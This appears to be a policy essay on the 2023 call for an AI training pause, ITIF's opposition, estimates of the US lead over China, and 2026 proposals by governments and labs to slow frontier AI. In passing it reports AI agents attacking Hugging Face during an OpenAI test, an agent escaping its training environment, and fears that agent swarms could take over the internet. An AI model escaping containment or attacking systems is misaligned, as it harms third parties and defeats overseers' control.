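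K3 did less well in hacking tests by the British and American governments, which shows that a country can be weeks behind at one skill and much further behind at another. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network in which K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models got to between 28 and 29. In another test, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, while the best models did so in about half of 41 tasks.

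For the same reason, Stanford's AI Index for 2026 only seems to contradict CAISI. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports the Index's finding that only 2.7 percent separated the top American and Chinese models. The gap between two models shrinks when both score close to full marks. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on a mathematics exam and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but on a harder, unpublished programming test they scored 44 and 78 percent.

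By November 2026 the lead seemed to be growing again. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, expects it to grow from between three and six months to nine, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper estimate. These are forecasts by journalists and commentators, so they are weaker evidence than the tests. Putting each figure into the formula with a six-month pause gives the following results.

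| Source of the estimate | Lead before (months) | Lead after, c = 0 | Lead after, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, smallest gap since 2023 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Parekh, forecast, November 2026 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Epoch AI, largest gap since 2023 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

Nobody has measured c, so its values here are assumptions. On most of these estimates, FLI was right that six months would not let China overtake, but if c is near zero, the pause would have used up most of a typical lead. Castro's claim that a unilateral pause has a real downside still holds under these estimates.

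### Why the lead moved when nobody paused

The US lead has shrunk and grown by several months at a time without any pause, so other factors must have changed it. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were six to ten months behind at the start of 2025 and four to seven months behind in a later analysis, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Many of the best open models are Chinese.

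Access to American technology is part of the explanation. Parekh says Chinese developers relied on NVIDIA chips smuggled into China, NVIDIA chips rented in data centres abroad, and the output of American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated methods of distillation, which means training a model on another model's output. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries the review, describes distillation as a way to offset American curbs on chips. Export controls slowed China less than they might have, because its developers found substitutes for the chips they could not buy.

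In November 2026 the American government and AI labs moved against all three sources. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes a new Commerce Department rule and a clampdown by American AI companies. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases and expects to take 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that halved Moonshot's rate of progress, the effect would be the same as setting c to 0.5 in the formula, and a six-month American pause would shorten the lead by three months instead of six.

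How much distillation contributed is uncertain. In 钛媒体's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), published in December 2026, Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng cites Anthropic's disclosure that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. But he points out that the companies have not confirmed the details, and that nobody can yet say how much distillation helped them. He also credits public research, open-source software and good engineering.

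Qi thinks the gap has reopened partly because American laboratories now use their own AI to speed up research. But some of the apparent change comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, making its index harder in late October. Qi says the same Kimi model that ranked fourth in the world on the old version now ranks twelfth, with 47 points against 65 for the leader.

The open release of models also limits any lead. Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average. Any laboratory in the world can build on these open models, whether or not American companies pause. Qi notes that American companies benefit too, having learned from DeepSeek how to run models more cheaply.

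ITIF has followed China's progress closely. ITIF's *For America to Win the AI Race, Keep Government's Hands Off* (2025) mentions its report on China's rapid advances in AI research and use, which a conservative commentator had quoted in arguing that America must lead. But Castro did not put protecting that lead above everything else. In July 2025 he called the return of NVIDIA's H20 chip to the Chinese market "a welcome course correction", in a comment quoted in ITIF's *Nvidia chief highlights approval for AI chip sales to China* (2025). NVIDIA had designed the H20 to comply with American export controls, and Castro thought that blocking it sent the wrong signal to companies and markets. His position is respectable, but selling chips to Chinese laboratories can also shrink America's lead, and someone who accepts that risk for the sake of trade can't reject a safety pause merely because it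 would shrink the lead.

### What would a smaller lead cost?

In *AI Race*, Pradyumna Prasad and Nicholas Welch supply the reasoning that Castro left out. They argue that the contest is more like the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, which had no finish line, than a marathon. In such a race, falling behind even briefly is dangerous. If China's leaders saw that they had caught up and did not expect it to last, they might decide to move against Taiwan while they could.

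This argument requires China to reach parity, but by most of the estimates above, a six-month pause would not have brought that about. It also assumes that a few months' advantage in models would soon become military power. Lospinoso told the senators in 2023 that America's weapons systems were "simply not AI-ready", which suggests that the armed forces were a bigger bottleneck than the laboratories. Prasad and Welch also make an exception if existential safety concerns become overwhelming, and FLI thought the concerns were already serious enough to justify a pause.

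FLI also replied that nobody "wins" by building systems nobody can control. If true, this is a strong reason for a coordinated pause but a poor one for a unilateral one, since China would then build the uncontrollable system a few months later.

Wright argued the opposite, that rushing ahead could give China the advantage. He thought China was much less likely to conquer America, or strangle its economy, than to stay stable while American society spun out of control. By rushing ahead, he wrote, America was making itself the canary in the coal mine while China stood back and watched. His argument works best for harms that hit the first country to adopt a technology widely, such as sudden unemployment or floods of political bots, and less well for dangers that cross borders. China also would not have long to watch, because open models are only about four months behind.

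## What did governments and AI companies do about a pause?

No leading AI lab stopped training in 2023, and no government imposed the moratorium that FLI had wanted as a fallback. For about three years, the US government did roughly what ITIF advised. In 2026, the heads of the leading labs began asking for a slowdown, though on terms quite different from FLI's.

### Voluntary promises and Senate forums

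In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven American AI companies had agreed to voluntary commitments on AI risks. None promised to stop training. Castro and Omaar called the deal "heartening" because officials and companies can write and revise such "soft law" much faster than Congress can pass a statute. They hoped the European Union would do the same and avoid heavy-handed rules such as its proposed AI Act. The EU adopted the Act the next year.

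In March, Castro saw no evidence of an unprecedented danger. Less than four months later, he and Omaar welcomed "responsible oversight of frontier AI models" and expected the commitments to change as the risks changed. ITIF seems to have objected much more to halts and binding law than to oversight.

OpenAI, one of the main companies concerned, was asking for more regulation than the White House settled for. It openly advocated licences for powerful models that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from another Washington think tank.

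That autumn Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues, including Rounds, held a series of AI Insight Forums to hear from experts. Castro spoke on privacy and liability on 8 November. In his written statement (Castro 2023), he cited the tech panic cycle and placed AI further along it than he and Grady had in May, writing that concerns were "quickly reaching the height of hysteria". These fears had not peaked in 2023, since the heads of leading laboratories were calling for a slowdown three years later.

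FLI had wanted developers to face liability for harm. Castro wanted to put it mainly on operators, the firms that deploy a system, because the maker of a language model cannot foresee every use of it, while a firm that builds a health-care application on the model should know what could go wrong there. This makes sense for ordinary products. But it would have given a laboratory little reason to hesitate before a training run, since the laboratory would answer mainly for the systems it ran itself. (OpenAI would still have been answerable for the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, because it was running the agents.)

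### From a pause to a ban

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, went further than the pause letter. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

Castro replied that December in The Dispatch, an American political magazine. In its summary of his article, ITIF says that calls for a ban rest on "speculation, not evidence", and recommends incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead. FLI had also asked for outside audits in 2023, but the two sides disagreed about timing. FLI wanted auditors to check new safety protocols while training was on hold, whereas incident monitoring is useful only after something has gone wrong, which works well for car safety but is a poor safeguard against irreversible harm.

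ITIF also equated a ban with outlawing "the advancement of knowledge itself". This is an exaggeration, since many countries ban building nuclear weapons but allow physics research.

### Where Washington agreed with ITIF

In the same month, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. R Street Institute's *Trump AI Executive Order Targets State Regulatory Overreach To Protect National Markets* explains that states with burdensome laws could lose federal broadband money, and that two federal agencies were to help examine laws that conflicted with national policy. In *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message on Fragmented State Laws*, Castro (2025) argued that the United States could not win the AI race with a growing patchwork of state rules. He thought federal action was "both prudent and justified" as long as Congress failed to act.

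CSIS said in *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* that there was little evidence that state laws were slowing AI development. It expected that overriding them before a federal framework existed would make people more worried about AI and slower to adopt it. If that is right, the order would have added to the harm from delay that ITIF wanted to avoid.

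In March 2026 the White House sent Congress the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a set of legislative recommendations. In *White House Gives Congress the Right Blueprint for AI Policy*, Castro (2026) called it "exactly the kind of AI agenda Congress should have been pursuing all along". He wrote that the United States would lead by removing barriers to deployment, not by "regulating from a place of fear".

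### Approval before release

The agreement did not last long. That spring, officials worried about Anthropic's Claude Mythos because it was good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced systems to be "proven safe" before release, much as regulators review new drugs, but the White House soon softened its position.

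This was far milder than a pause, since companies could have kept training models. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, still opposed it, although he called the worries about cybersecurity "legitimate". He argued that AI models are information products, closer to publishing than to drugs, and that the United States has long refused to require official permission for speech. He also argued that reviews would be slow, noting that the safety review of a new aircraft takes five to nine years, while laboratories often develop models in months. He added that foreign developers would carry on, and that a government with the power to hold up a release could use it against companies it disliked. He wanted Congress to give more money to CAISI, which tests models in partnership with their developers, and to improve the security of the software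 that attackers exploit.

The comparison with publishing is weakest for the ability that worried people, since an AI agent can break into a computer by itself, while a book about burglary needs a reader to act on it. Castro's point about political power was better, and events soon supported it. In June Trump signed an order setting up evaluations of frontier models. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that also opposes pre-approval, notes that by its own terms the order is voluntary and creates no licensing regime. Yet at the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress regards this as formalising a practice of government approval.

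OpenAI thus faced the political discretion Castro had warned about, without a law to set criteria or a deadline. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, wants mandatory vetting instead of this "ad hoc governance". He agrees with Castro that CAISI needs more money, and considers its $15 million budget too small to assess models systematically. But any check before release, voluntary or mandatory, comes too late to prevent accidents inside a laboratory, such as the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that July.

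### The laboratories ask for a slowdown

That month 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, whereas the only signatories from a leading laboratory near the top of FLI's letter had been three research scientists at DeepMind. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

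The employees who signed wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and concluded that somebody should make a coordinated slowdown possible. Castro had started from much the same premise in 2023 but concluded that a pause was pointless.

Amodei went further on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that a pause "made little sense" when the 2023 letter called for one, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought that models were an almost endless source of insight and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet.

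His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of its own employees, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because it is legally difficult.
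- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Musk, who had signed FLI's letter, posted that "Dario is right", and that Altman, who had not signed it, told employees OpenAI was considering slowing development. A Google scientist who signed the July statement listed Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, among the leaders who had publicly supported the ability to slow down. Castro responded to Amodei's essay four days later, arguing for safeguards instead of a slowdown.

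Parekh writes that Jensen Huang, who runs NVIDIA, has disagreed with Amodei all year over China and open-source AI. Amodei wants the United States to maintain export controls while it seeks an understanding with Beijing. ITIF is closer to Huang on export controls, since Castro had welcomed the return of NVIDIA's H20 chip to China.

### The response in Washington

Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*), and he called the warnings exaggerated (NPR, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). His position was close to the case Castro made in March 2023. On 14 September he went further than Castro had, saying that a strong, smart president was the only "guardrail" AI needed (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail"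 AI needs*).

His administration was less dismissive in practice. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and by November it had issued a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators for the whole industry. The hotline falls far short of a coordinated pause, but by reporting accidents to each other, the two governments have begun to share the kind of information a pause would require.

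Amodei's second essay, in November, outlined a possible law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of frontier AI. Anthropic already uses a 14-day version of the speed limit internally, according to Parekh. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

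Congress might be more receptive in 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, reported that lawmakers were already more willing to regulate AI in September, though probably not quickly. Any law would also have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees that as a chance for a modest compromise.

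### Limits based on capability

OpenAI's leaders proposed something closer to FLI's original idea. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 23 November, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had called for industry-wide limits based on a measure called perplexity. A week later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the plan in *People must remain in control of the future*. Labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

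Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Researchers average the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each word that actually came next, which gives the "loss", then raise *e* to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Kahn had complained in 2023 that FLI never defined a model's "power", and this is a belated attempt to do so.

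Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model skills such as writing code and solving science problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

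| Proposal | Length | Trigger | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI, March 2023 | At least six months | None; immediate for anything more powerful than GPT-4 | All laboratories |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Until scientists agree and the public approves | Any attempt to build superintelligence | Everyone |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody yet |
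| Amodei, September 2026 | No halt; might gain a year or two | Models whose safeguards evaluators have not yet confirmed | Anthropic, then companies in democracies, then other countries |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Until a laboratory shows adequate safeguards | Reaching an agreed level of capability | Laboratories that agree |

FLI set a minimum period, while Amodei and OpenAI set conditions. Setting conditions addresses the complaint that six months was arbitrary, but it makes the losses from delay harder to predict. A lax version of OpenAI's plan might not delay anything, but a strict version would become an indefinite halt if Westover is right that nobody knows how to make a compelling safety case for a dangerously capable model. OpenAI has not chosen between the two. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman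 and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

### The pauses that did happen

On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its closed training environment. It also delayed the launch of its Astra model that September to strengthen safeguards, though delaying a launch does not stop training.

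These pauses show that a leading laboratory can stop its most advanced work at short notice, without a law, and start again. Pethokoukis had feared in 2023 that a six-month halt would become permanent, but OpenAI resumed after 11 days. But OpenAI had an obvious reason to stop and a specific problem to fix. FLI's pause would have started without an accident, and its list of tasks included setting up much of a national regulatory system.

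The pauses' effect on competition is less clear. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but it used this claim to argue that rivals should accept the same rules, and Constantin reports no figure. Eleven days is about 6 percent of six months. Even if Chinese developers had gained a full day for each day of the pause, the American lead would have shrunk by about a third of a month. The lead might not have shrunk at all, even if OpenAI lost ground to Anthropic and Google, because it also depends on the best models from other American companies.

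The pauses did not address FLI's hardest problem, getting competitors to stop together. OpenAI did not need to verify what other companies were doing, and it could bear 11 days of disadvantage more easily than six months.

### How much influence did ITIF have?

Federal policy matched ITIF's advice fairly well from the voluntary commitments of July 2023 to the framework of March 2026. The most direct sign of ITIF's involvement is that the Senate heard from both Castro and Omaar in late 2023. The invitations show that senators wanted ITIF's view, but not that it changed anyone's mind.

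Castro's statements on the commitments, the December order and the March framework came after the White House had acted, so they cannot have caused those decisions. ITIF's earlier papers might have helped, but officials were hearing the same advice from several sources and would have had plenty of support for the same policies without ITIF. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations* (2025) praised the December order, as R Street did, and both organisations had published arguments against the pause letter in 2023.

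The labs would also have continued without Castro's argument. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the July 2026 statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Competition of that kind is enough to explain why the 2023 letter failed.

Influence is easier to detect when an adviser and a government want different things. Approval before release is formally voluntary, as Castro preferred. But when the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, the company complied.
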